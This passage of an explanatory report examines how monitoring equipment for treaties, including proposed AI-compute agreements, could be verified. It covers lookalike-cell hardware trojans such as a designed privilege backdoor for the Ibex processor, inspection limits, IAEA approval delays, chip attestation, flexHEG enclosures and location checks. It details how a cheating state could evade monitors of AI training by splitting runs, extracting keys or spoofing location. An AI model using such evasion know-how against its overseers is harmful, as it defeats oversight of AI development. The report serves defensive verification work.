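Manufacturers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. Changing the doping can alter what a transistor does without moving a wire or adding a part. Becker and colleagues published the first trojans of this kind in 2013. The usual physical check, which compares pictures of the chip with the layout, would not reveal these trojans because the two would match.

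Inspectors could still find such a change in principle, because some electron microscope techniques make differences in doping visible. But in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) expect that getting good images of a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) called detection "extremely difficult" in practice for large, advanced designs.

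Dorschel and colleagues found a simpler way to evade inspection by microscope. Engineers build chips from libraries of small standard circuits called cells. In all four libraries the team studied, some cells did different jobs but looked the same, or almost the same, in the available images. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The team used such lookalikes to design, but not manufacture, a backdoor that makes Ibex, an open-source processor, treat every program as fully privileged.

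The remedy adds little overhead, but it only helps with chips that have not been designed yet. For the most vulnerable library, the team told the design software to avoid nine types of cell, which would leave no suitable target for a lookalike swap. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and the penalties in speed and power were below 0.05%.

It also assumes an attacker who can swap cells but can't change how the foundry works. Dorschel and colleagues write that no defence is practical against an essentially unrestricted attacker, and they exclude that case to make the problem manageable. This is reasonable for commercial chips, but in a treaty one side may suspect that the other's government controls the foundry.

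### What each check can find

| Check | What it can find | Cost | Known good sample needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and reverse engineering | Circuits that look different from the layout | High, and usually destroys the chip | No, but a trusted layout makes it much easier |
| Electrical and side-channel comparison | Changes big enough to affect timing or power use | Low per chip | Yes, usually |
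| Formal checks of the design | Breaches of rules that someone has written down | Mostly expert time | No, but needs the design files and a specification |
| Split manufacturing | Nothing directly, but makes a targeted change harder | High, since two factories have to cooperate | No |
| Destructive sampling | Visible changes in enough chips to turn up in the sample | The chips destroyed, plus imaging | The same as for imaging |

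The best public evidence on imaging comes from a test by Puschner and colleagues. A red team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, and a blue team looked for differences between the layouts and microscope images, according to a summary from the cryptologists' association, IACR (2022). The chips' features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Electronics For You reports that the blue team found every change in the three chips with larger features, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. It missed some changes in the 28-nanometre chip.

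That is a good result for chips of that size, but at the same rate a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a better method and found all the red team's changes, so the original analysis was responsible for some of the misses. But they also found that cells become harder to tell apart as features shrink, which they expect to continue, and today's AI chips have features far smaller than 28 nanometres.

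If inspectors don't trust the layout, they have to work out from the images what the circuits do. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes how researchers have moved from doing this by hand to using graph theory and machine learning, and lists problems that nobody has yet addressed.

Electrical comparison is much cheaper. Inspectors run the same operations on a suspect chip and a reference chip, then compare timing or power use. *Two Countermeasures* roughly estimates that this method typically misses trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. In a chip with a billion transistors, a trojan of just under 100,000 transistors could escape detection, enough for more than twenty complete 6502 processors. The estimate dates from 2015 and newer methods may do better, but ordinary differences between good chips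 will always hide some small changes.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes power measurements as a screening step. Most chips would pass quickly, a few would be reviewed by a person or tested further, and fewer still would get a full forensic examination. This seems a sensible use of the method.

To get a reference, inspectors can measure several chips from a batch, take them apart, and use the measurements if the chips look clean under a microscope. Any trojan the microscope missed becomes part of the reference. If the trojan was in the design or the masks, every chip in the batch has it, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

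Engineers can formally check a chip's design before it is made. They write down a rule, such as "no request without permission can reach this memory", and use software to prove that the design always obeys it. The proof covers even the rarest trigger, which testing can't do. But it covers only that rule, and engineers can't easily write a rule against every possible extra function. It also doesn't show that the foundry made the chip as designed.

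In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and another adds the upper layers of wiring, so the first factory doesn't see the whole design and can't easily tell which transistors to alter. Two rivals could each run one of the factories. But the rival running the second factory would still have the last chance to tamper, because it would have the finished chips to itself. Split manufacturing also doesn't protect against the designer, who knows the whole layout.

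The value of destructive sampling depends on where the change was made. A change to the masks appears in every chip made from them, so taking apart one chip is enough if the change is visible. Swaps during shipping may affect only a few chips. Suppose 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 are altered. Inspectors would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. If only ten were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 2,600.

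Designers can also build a trojan detector into the chip. But as *Two Countermeasures* points out, a dishonest manufacturer could alter the detector too.

### The case for several layers

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats from design through manufacturing and the available countermeasures, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It argues for several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would carry out verification, and companies would share data in ways that protect their secrets.

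The argument for layering checks is convincing because they miss different things. A doping change that a microscope misses might show up when a chip's power use is compared with that of a reference chip. A backdoor in the design would pass both checks, since the layout and the reference chip would contain it too, but a formal check might find it. Some combinations add less than they seem to. If inspectors approved the reference chip by imaging it, then imaging and comparison with that chip can both miss the same doping change.

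Stricter checks for critical chips also make sense. A working group of NDIA, the US defence industry's association, recommended something similar: a new review process to approve commercial foundries for selected military chips. In an AI agreement, the chips inside the monitoring equipment would be obvious candidates for the strictest checks, since there would be far fewer of them than of the AI chips they monitored.

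The neutral verifier is harder to imagine, because two rivals would have to agree on an organization that both trusted with chip designs. That organization would hold secrets from many companies and, like the IAEA, would be a target for theft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by not requiring a processor that both sides trust.

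### Can AI do the checking?

AI could make several of these checks cheaper, particularly those that depend on expert time. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tried this on part of an open-source AI accelerator designed by Nvidia. Their automated system used language models to list what needed protecting, describe a threat and write tests for it. In simulation, 30 of 31 requests reached other parts of the accelerator without any check of the sender's permission. The other request went to an unused address.

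Hasan and colleagues don't claim that this makes the accelerator vulnerable, because the rest of a chip might block such requests. The system found a missing safeguard in readable, public design files. Finding a function that a skilled engineer has disguised is likely to be much harder, and the case study did not test that.

They also require simulation and formal proofs to support whatever the AI produces. This would suit a treaty well, because the host and the inspector could each rerun a simulation or check a proof on their own computers without having to trust the AI that produced it. A clean report without a proof would be much weaker evidence, since the host might have trained or prompted the AI to overlook something.

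Machine learning may help with images too. When Puschner's team published its results, Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reported the hope that machine learning would find the changes missed on the smallest chips. Dorschel and colleagues later found them through better analysis, but with a conventional statistical method. No algorithm can find a difference that the image doesn't contain, so AI won't distinguish identical-looking cells without better images or better libraries.

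Training data is also hard to get, because companies don't like to share their designs. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) examines a technique that lets several organizations train a model together without sharing their data.

### Where the NSA's numbers came from

People can sometimes remove suspicion about something by showing where it came from, rather than examining it. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to make and check digital signatures. A hash function generated part of each equation from a number called a seed, so nobody could easily choose a curve and work backwards to its seed. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried a vast number of them and kept one whose curve had a weakness that only it knew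 about.

The suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. According to the most popular story about the seeds, an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, made them by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reported that the NIST curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had initialized from the clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) independently rewrote the procedure and reproduced the seeds of the main curves.

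This greatly limits what the NSA could have done. Valsorda supposes that it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, about 2^26 possibilities, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates that followed. That gives about 2^30 choices, roughly a billion. The best-known proposal for how the NSA might have hidden a weakness needed about 2^70 choices, a trillion times as many, so the finding rules out that method. Valsorda argues that 2^30 choices would be too few to plant any backdoor that only the NSA could use.

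The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that one seed from a less-used family of curves and most of the curves' starting points are also unexplained. The discovery doesn't prove that the curves are secure against every future attack. It also has no bearing on whether a particular chip that uses them contains a trojan, since one could leak the secret key while the chip produced valid signatures.

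The evidence was persuasive because anyone can run the same short program and get exactly the same seeds. Nobody can rerun a foundry and get an identical chip, but the design stage is easier to reproduce. Two sides could run the same software on the same files, each on its own computers, and compare hashes of the resulting layouts. This would catch tampering on one side's computers, but not a flaw in software that both sides used.

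The NSA could have prevented 26 years of speculation by keeping its program and publishing it with the curves. Chip designers could similarly record their input files, software versions and random choices as they work, rather than relying on memory decades later.

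## Can equipment that takes years to approve withstand AI-assisted attacks?

Good records can show where a design came from, but the design can still contain an honest mistake. If the mistake is found after approval, the two sides have to repair the equipment and approve it again. The IAEA has often needed years to approve a device, and its cameras then stay in service for a decade or two. AI is helping both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. Whether monitoring equipment can withstand AI-assisted attacks depends largely on how fast the two sides can approve a repair.

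### How the IAEA approves a device

*Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, follows a safeguards instrument from its first list of requirements to its disposal. Designers turn the requirements into a prototype, which the agency tests in working nuclear plants to see whether inspectors can use it and whether it bothers the operators. As the design matures, an independent team looks for vulnerabilities, working through a different government's support programme from the one developing the device.

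The agency then decides whether to authorize the device. It checks that the device meets the requirements, that someone has assessed its security and reliability, and that manuals are ready. It also runs unattended systems at headquarters, typically for 90 days, about as long as they will have to run between inspectors' visits. After that, the host has to accept the device, and technicians have to install it site by site.

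According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a programme that scouts for new technology identified more than 400 candidates in five years, but these led to only 22 authorized instruments.

A device that fails its vulnerability review late in development can waste years of work. In *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010) describe having reviewers work with the designers from the start, an idea a Moscow physics institute first suggested in 1998. They used it to develop an improved adhesive seal. This approach catches flaws while they are still cheap to fix, but it adds cost and delays deployment. Reviewers who helped design a seal may also be slower to see its flaws.

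Attackers have opportunities at every stage of the equipment's life. Haddal and colleagues point out that the market for safeguards equipment is so small that a supplier can usually tell who the customer is, which makes the equipment easier to target. Retired equipment can also show an adversary how the agency's seals work and whether anyone noticed an earlier attack. They recommend keeping custody of old devices until they are destroyed. This would also have helped with the server the agency forgot to wipe.

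### Twenty-two years to change the cameras

The IAEA began planning its current generation of cameras in 2003, when the previous model, designed in the mid-1990s, was nearing the end of its life. ISPO's *Liaisons* (2009), the newsletter of a US office that supports IAEA safeguards, reports that the IAEA awarded the contract in late 2004, that the developers finished the detailed design in March 2007, and that final acceptance was expected in July 2010. Some of the work was already six months late, partly because key staff had left and the IAEA had been slow to specify the encryption.

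Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, reported that NGSS cameras were in use in the field and would replace more than 1,200 older cameras within four to five years. In August 2025, the IAEA described the replacement as almost complete.

| Equipment | Early milestone | Ready for use | Replacement across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance camera | Project began in 2003 | In the field by October 2014 | Almost complete in August 2025 |
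| Passive seal that inspectors can check on site | Requirements published in June 2020 | Authorized in late 2021 | Still under way in mid-2025 |
| Electronic seal | Field tests began in 2020 | Authorization expected in early 2022 | Eight facilities by mid-2025 |
| Robot for checking spent fuel in ponds | Technology competition in 2018 | Authorized in the year to June 2025 | Used at several facilities |

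The delay had other causes besides approval. Technicians can reach some cameras only when a reactor shuts down, and the agency wanted to get full use out of older cameras it had bought recently. As a result, in 2025 it was still installing cameras whose basic design dated from 2007. The developers planned for fifteen to twenty years of service, and in 2022 the agency expected to need a successor some time after 2028.

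The passive seal was authorized faster, probably because it has no electronics. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) cites requirements that the IAEA published in June 2020, about eighteen months before it authorized the seal. Eighteen months understates the effort, since the agency had wanted a better seal for years. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) explains that the new seal had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and be acceptable to other inspectorates sharing it.

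Laboratory tests of the electronic seal found deficiencies in its hardware and software. The engineers dealt with them, but the IAEA reported that waiting for the outside vulnerability assessment had delayed the last fixes.

### Why a patch reopens the argument

A phone company can release a patch overnight and fix any problems later, but both sides of a treaty have to treat a patched device as a new one. The program's hash no longer matches the one the inspector approved, so the inspector has to authenticate the new version. The host has to certify it too, in case the patch causes the device to leak information. Haddal and colleagues recommend another vulnerability review after any modification, before the device goes back into use.

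Germany's support programme gives the IAEA new firmware for its cameras when testing or field use reveals a problem. But reviewing even one feature can take a long time. In 2020, a US-supported team finished assessing how one camera module monitors its cables. In January 2022, the agency was still waiting for the final report, and it expected to add the related features to its review software in mid-2023.

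Running approved software on a different computer can also require more testing. The agency authorized its new image-review program for use at headquarters in 2021, but the program needed further tests and features before inspectors could use it on laptops in the field. The previous program had been in use for more than two decades and had become hard to maintain, according to Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*.

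Replacing flawed equipment instead of patching it would be expensive. In mid-2025 the IAEA safeguards department had about 55,600 registered items, which had cost more than €259 million and were spread over its headquarters and 59 states. It already expects that from the late 2020s, normal replacement will cost more than past levels of funding would cover.

### A flaw in year 4

Suppose two states freeze the design of a monitoring device in year 0 and approve it in year 3. In year 4 someone finds a serious flaw, and re-approval takes two years. By the end of year 6, the states have had one year of monitoring they believed was sound, and the device was flawed during that year too. If installing the repaired version takes another four years, the flawed version will stay in place at the last site until year 10.

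In the meantime, the host and the inspector have to choose between flawed monitoring and none. If the flaw could leak the host's secrets, the host will want the device switched off at once. If it could let the host fake a result, the inspector will probably prefer to keep the device running and trust it less. Suppose the flaw raises *r*, the chance that a cheating host has rigged the device, from 1% to 20%. A clean result could then multiply the odds that the host is honest by at most five, rather than a hundred. Inspectors can supplement this weak evidence with extra visits or a second kind of device.

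The inspector also has to decide how much to tell the host about a flaw. The host can't approve a patch without learning what it fixes, but a host that wants to cheat could exploit the flaw until the patch is installed.

More flaws will probably follow. Let *T* be the average time between approval of one version and discovery of its next serious flaw, and let *R* be the time needed to approve a repair. The device is free of known serious flaws for a share *T*/(*T* + *R*) of its life:

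| Average time until the next flaw | Repair takes two years | Repair takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% | 98% |
| 1 year | 33% | 92% |
| 3 months | 11% | 75% |

This assumes that people keep finding flaws at the same rate, which is probably too pessimistic for a small program because it may soon have no flaws left. Still, if AI shortens the time until the next discovery from five years to three months, a two-year approval process would leave the device with a known flaw almost all the time. A one-month process would keep it usable for most of its life.

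### From a flaw to a working attack

AI systems can already find real flaws in published code and chip designs. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found in the libraries. Hasan and colleagues' automated system found a missing permission check in part of an open-source AI accelerator.

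Neither project attacked a sealed device in someone else's building, but both worked from readable code or design files, which a host also receives when it certifies jointly designed equipment. These files are ideal for a cheating host to search with AI, so it seems prudent to assume that the host will find any flaw in them that a good AI system can find.

Using the flaw is harder, because the host has to reach it in a device that may have no network connection and sits inside a tamper-indicating housing. The host then has to change what the device reports without invalidating the digital signatures, leaving a gap in the record, or leaving marks that an inspector would notice. AI helps most with the work an attacker can do on its own computers, and much less with opening a housing.

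Isolation is also weaker protection against a host than against a distant hacker. The host controls the room, the power supply and whatever is in front of the camera. A host that has received a sample for certification can practise attacks on it, where failure has no consequences.

Cameras with the same firmware share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds one flaw could exploit it at many sites. The host would still need access to each camera and would risk getting caught each time. If the equipment sends data to Vienna, an outsider might also be able to exploit a flaw through the data link. An outside attack could harm the host as much as the agency, so both would have a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

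### Which devices could be proved correct?

AI can also write formal proofs that a program does not have certain flaws, like the proofs engineers use to check chip designs. The host and the inspector can each check such a proof for themselves.

Until recently, these proofs took too much work for most equipment. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer), took 20 person-years. In the project reported by Anthropic and Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 libraries.

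Each proof covers only particular properties. For example, the proofs for one library, written for RISC-V processors, show that single-threaded test programs built from it, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is valuable because attackers often get into devices through memory errors. But a camera without memory errors could still sign the wrong picture. The host and the inspector would have to agree on what else to prove, such as "the device signs every picture exactly once" or "nothing except the verdict reaches the display".

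Some verification devices have programs simple enough to prove correct in full. The program in IBX II, the information barrier built around a 1970s processor, is so short that specialists could probably prove that its verdict depends only on the score and the threshold. An electronic seal is also a good candidate because its program mainly monitors a loop, keeps time, logs openings and signs the log. Passive seals and Kowitt and colleagues' analog circuit have no program, so they need neither such a proof nor software patches.

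A surveillance camera is harder to verify because it also processes images, manages storage and communicates over a network. The two sides could separate the most important part from the rest and prove it correct. *The IAEA's Universal Instrument Token* (Schwier, 2014) describes the agency's wish to keep secret keys on certified, tamper-protected devices. A small component that only signs data would be much easier to verify than the camera around it. But the proof would also have to cover the path from the image sensor to that component, since a flaw there could let someone alter a picture before it was signed.

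The deep-learning software that helps inspectors review images probably can't be proved correct. Nobody can write an exact rule for what a moving cask looks like in every possible picture, so there is no complete specification to check the software against. Inspectors can limit the damage by checking a random sample of the images that the software did not flag.

A proof about the program also doesn't rule out a hardware trojan in the processor or a scene staged by the host. It may help most with re-approval. After a patch, both sides can rerun the proof checker on their own computers, and if the agreed properties still hold, their experts can concentrate on whatever the proof doesn't cover. If the hardware is unchanged, they should also be able to skip most of the radiation and environmental tests. Together, these changes could plausibly shorten a two-year re-approval to a few months or less.

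### Ways to repair equipment faster

A treaty could set the rules for updates before anyone needs one. START I gave the host 30 days to examine a new model of radiation detector, and a similar deadline could apply to small software changes. The device would accept an update only if both sides had signed it, so neither could alter the program alone. Haddal and colleagues recommend getting the hash of new software through a different channel from the software itself, for example by post or telephone. The update function still gives attackers another way into the device, and a host that benefits from a flaw could refuse to sign the repair. The treaty could discourage such refusals by allowing additional inspections until the host signs.

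The two sides could also approve two different designs at the start and keep copies of the second on site, under joint seal, as spares. Two different designs are less likely to fail together, as with a seal and a camera on the same cask. With a spare available, the host can also insist on switching off a device that leaks information without ending the monitoring. But approving a second design nearly doubles the work, and two designs that use the same software library may share a flaw. The IAEA has had some of this variety by accident, because its old and new cameras worked side by side for years.

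Fixed-function devices, whose programs nobody can change, avoid the risk of a malicious update. This design suits seals and simple detectors, which have little that can go wrong and are cheap to replace. It would be a poor choice for a complicated device, because fixing a flaw would mean replacing the hardware at every site. For cameras, updates agreed in advance are probably better, preferably with a core that has been proved correct and rarely has to change.

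Continuous testing would help with any of these. Reviewers usually assess a device with the tools they have at the time, but attackers can use better ones for as long as it is in service. The inspectorate could keep copies of each approved device and search them for flaws again whenever a much better AI system became available. The host could do the same with its own copies, and might have better AI than the inspectorate. Testing would reveal more flaws than the parties hear about now, and without a quick way to approve repairs, many could remain unfixed. But an inspector who knows about a flaw can rely less on that device and check its old records for signs that someone has already exploited it.

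## What equipment would monitor an agreement on AI computing?

No agreement on AI computing exists, so states have not had to approve equipment for monitoring one. The equipment needed would depend on what the agreement restricted. Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialized chips working together, often for months. An agreement might limit the size of these training runs, require states to declare the models they train, or forbid undeclared data centres.

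*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. They would need records made while the chips were running.

| Rule | What the inspector needs to know | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | What each group of chips computed, and for how long | Records signed by the chips, power readings, re-running samples of the work |
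| No undeclared models | Whether declared work accounts for nearly all the chips' time | The same records, compared with the number of chips |
| No undeclared data centres | Where nearly all AI chips are | Registers, inspections, location checks, intelligence |

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over thirty days they can provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the host's declared work accounts for 6.9 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours are enough for about 4 × 10^23 operations. That is below an assumed limit of 10^24, but three such months would exceed it. An inspector who accepted a 4% gap every month could therefore miss a prohibited run.

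### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six layers of verification and intends each to work without the others:

1. Security features inside the AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy or fingerprint the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
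4. Whistleblower programmes let staff report violations in confidence.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Governments use their intelligence agencies.

For the third layer, the inspector also re-runs random parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check that it gives the declared results. The inspector then estimates how much time and power the work should have needed. If the host was secretly running a second job, the declared job will seem too slow or the chips will have used more power than estimated. Sensors can go onto existing chips, but the estimates have a margin of error in which the host could hide a small job.

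The last three layers need little new technology. Developing a leading model has taken many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state could give secret work to a small, loyal group, which could shrink as AI does more of the work.

Like seals and cameras, the layers protect better when their weaknesses differ. A secret data centre with older chips might escape the first three layers, because the chips could lack the right security features and nobody would have fitted taps or sensors there.

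### How hostile a state, and how many years?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating and has physical access to its own chips. They want verification to make violations far harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. They doubt that power readings alone would be enough, since a host could slow its training by 20% to make it look like ordinary use of a finished model.

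They also propose a simpler restriction, in which chips would work in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling and watch it with cameras, without seeing the host's code.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make four pessimistic assumptions:

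- developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do;
- militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- a treaty might have to cover even that work.

The first assumption would turn an exemption for small data centres into a loophole. Baker and colleagues also count scattered chips, but they consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Harack and colleagues also rely less on checks based on personnel, which they consider useful support but less suitable as the main basis of an agreement.

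Baker and colleagues list the research each layer needs, while the other works estimate how long some of the equipment would take:

| Equipment | Estimated time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks by signal timing | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Security processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
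| Simple devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps only several months | Harack and colleagues |
| New features inside AI chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows one to four years to build features into all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, which makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the new chips would replace the older ones for this work between late 2030 and late 2034.

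The estimate of "several months" for the simplest devices seems optimistic if two rivals have to approve them. Even the IAEA's new passive seal took about eighteen months. A crisis could speed up approval, but it would not give either side a better way to find a hidden function in a device.

### How a chip could report on itself

Monitoring inside the chip would combine several features, some of which commercial chips already have:

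1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Whenever the chip starts, a small built-in program checks the signature on the firmware and refuses to load an unapproved version. This is called secure boot.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it together with a hash of its firmware, and the inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. This is remote attestation, and the random number stops the host from replaying an old answer.
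4. When the host runs a job, the firmware hashes the program, the data, the starting weights and the finished weights. It signs a record of these hashes and the amount of computing used.
5. The firmware also keeps a count of its records where the host can't change it, so a deleted record leaves a gap.
6. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether anyone has opened the equipment to reach the key or the circuits.

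Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, and a host splits a run of 3 × 10^24 into four equal jobs. Each job is below the limit, but each later job's starting weights have the same hash as the previous job's final weights, so the inspector can add up the operations from all four. If the host altered the weights slightly between jobs, the hashes would no longer match, and the host would have to explain where the new starting weights came from.

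The records identify files without showing their contents. A host could label a model's weights as ordinary data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem. The inspector would also need a way to test the files without learning the host's secrets.

In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed extending attestation to an entire data centre. His scheme would combine signed statements from the centre's processors and network equipment with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered. He noted that much of the technology existed but lacked standards, and an agreement can't easily require something that nobody has precisely specified.

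### Whose keys and firmware?

The signed records can be trusted only if the signing keys have stayed secret. Someone who copied a key during manufacture could put valid signatures on false records.

Another risk is that the maker, which has the power to sign firmware, could approve a version that leaves out some jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring that power to the inspector. The host would probably object, since the inspector could then install spying software. It would be fairer to require both sides' signatures, as a treaty could for other updates.

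Other parts also belong to the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The built-in startup program often cannot be changed, so a flaw in it may last as long as the chip. The server's main processor, which may come from another company, helps check the AI chip. The circuits must also be free of hidden changes, and nobody can yet show that a modern chip meets this requirement.

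A large training run needs many chips, and a chip that keeps no records could be connected to chips that do. The record-keeping chips could be set to require attestation from every other chip before exchanging data. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypting the links between chips. This could help show which chips had worked together. Confidential computing protects a job's code and data from the computer's owner. Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, but newer versions may cover more.

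Existing security features would probably not stop a determined state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already has built-in keys, secure boot and attestation, but its designers meant these to protect customers sharing a cloud service, not to protect the chip from an owner with laboratory equipment. Researchers published physical attacks on commercial secure processors in 2025. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

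Some products, including iPhones, have become much harder to break into, so better security is possible. But fixing a hardware flaw may require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose monitoring an AI chip with a separate processor beside it. Their "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, consists of this guarantee processor and a secure enclosure around it and the chip. The processor observes the chip's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate recording whether the chip complied. The inspector sees the certificate but not the model, so the device is a kind of information barrier.

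The guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, and its makers could publish its design without revealing the AI chip's secrets. But it would still have to do a fair amount of computing. Repeating the work of one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. The processor also needs trustworthy measurements, because even a perfect processor will sign a false certificate if it receives false data.

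Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting any answer that at least two of them give. This would help if one contained a hidden switch, but not if all three shared a flawed design. They also acknowledge that using more suppliers could create more chances for sabotage.

The enclosure could surround one chip, a server or a whole rack. Small secure processors already have strong enclosures, but AI chips produce far more heat, which has to get out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enclosure that erases the signing key and other secrets if it detects tampering, and optionally destroys the AI chip too.

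"Flexible" means the parties could change the rules later if enough of them signed the update. This would be useful because AI methods change quickly, but it would carry the same risks as other software updates.

### Proving where a chip is

None of this equipment can monitor a chip that the host has moved to a secret building. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but it can't reply early to seem closer.

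Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could check chip locations worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. But the method locates whatever device holds the key. If the host extracted the key and put it in another computer, the inspector would see the right location while the chip was somewhere else. Even a correct location doesn't show what the chip is computing.

Current US proposals mainly target smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips to help keep them out of China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow verification by inspections, company statements or location signals. In mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to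 the annual defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering legislation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but not in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Both claims could be true, since a tracking signal that catches ordinary smugglers might not withstand tampering by a state that can take chips apart.

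### China's questions about the H20

The bill soon gave China a reason to distrust American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and supply documents.

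Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that backdoors and kill switches would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and it may have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. But it had no easy way to check Nvidia's denial. The Soviets at Votkinsk had a similar problem because they lacked the detailed drawings of CargoScan. A proposal in Congress makes it reasonable to ask whether the H20 already had a tracking function, but it doesn't show that the chip had one.

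An agreement could make location checks easier to accept by applying them to both sides' chips, letting both sides examine the design, and keeping the checks separate from any means of switching chips off. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. This would help enforce an agreement, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI, so a host could more easily accept a device that only reports a chip's location.

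### Is evidence of tampering enough?

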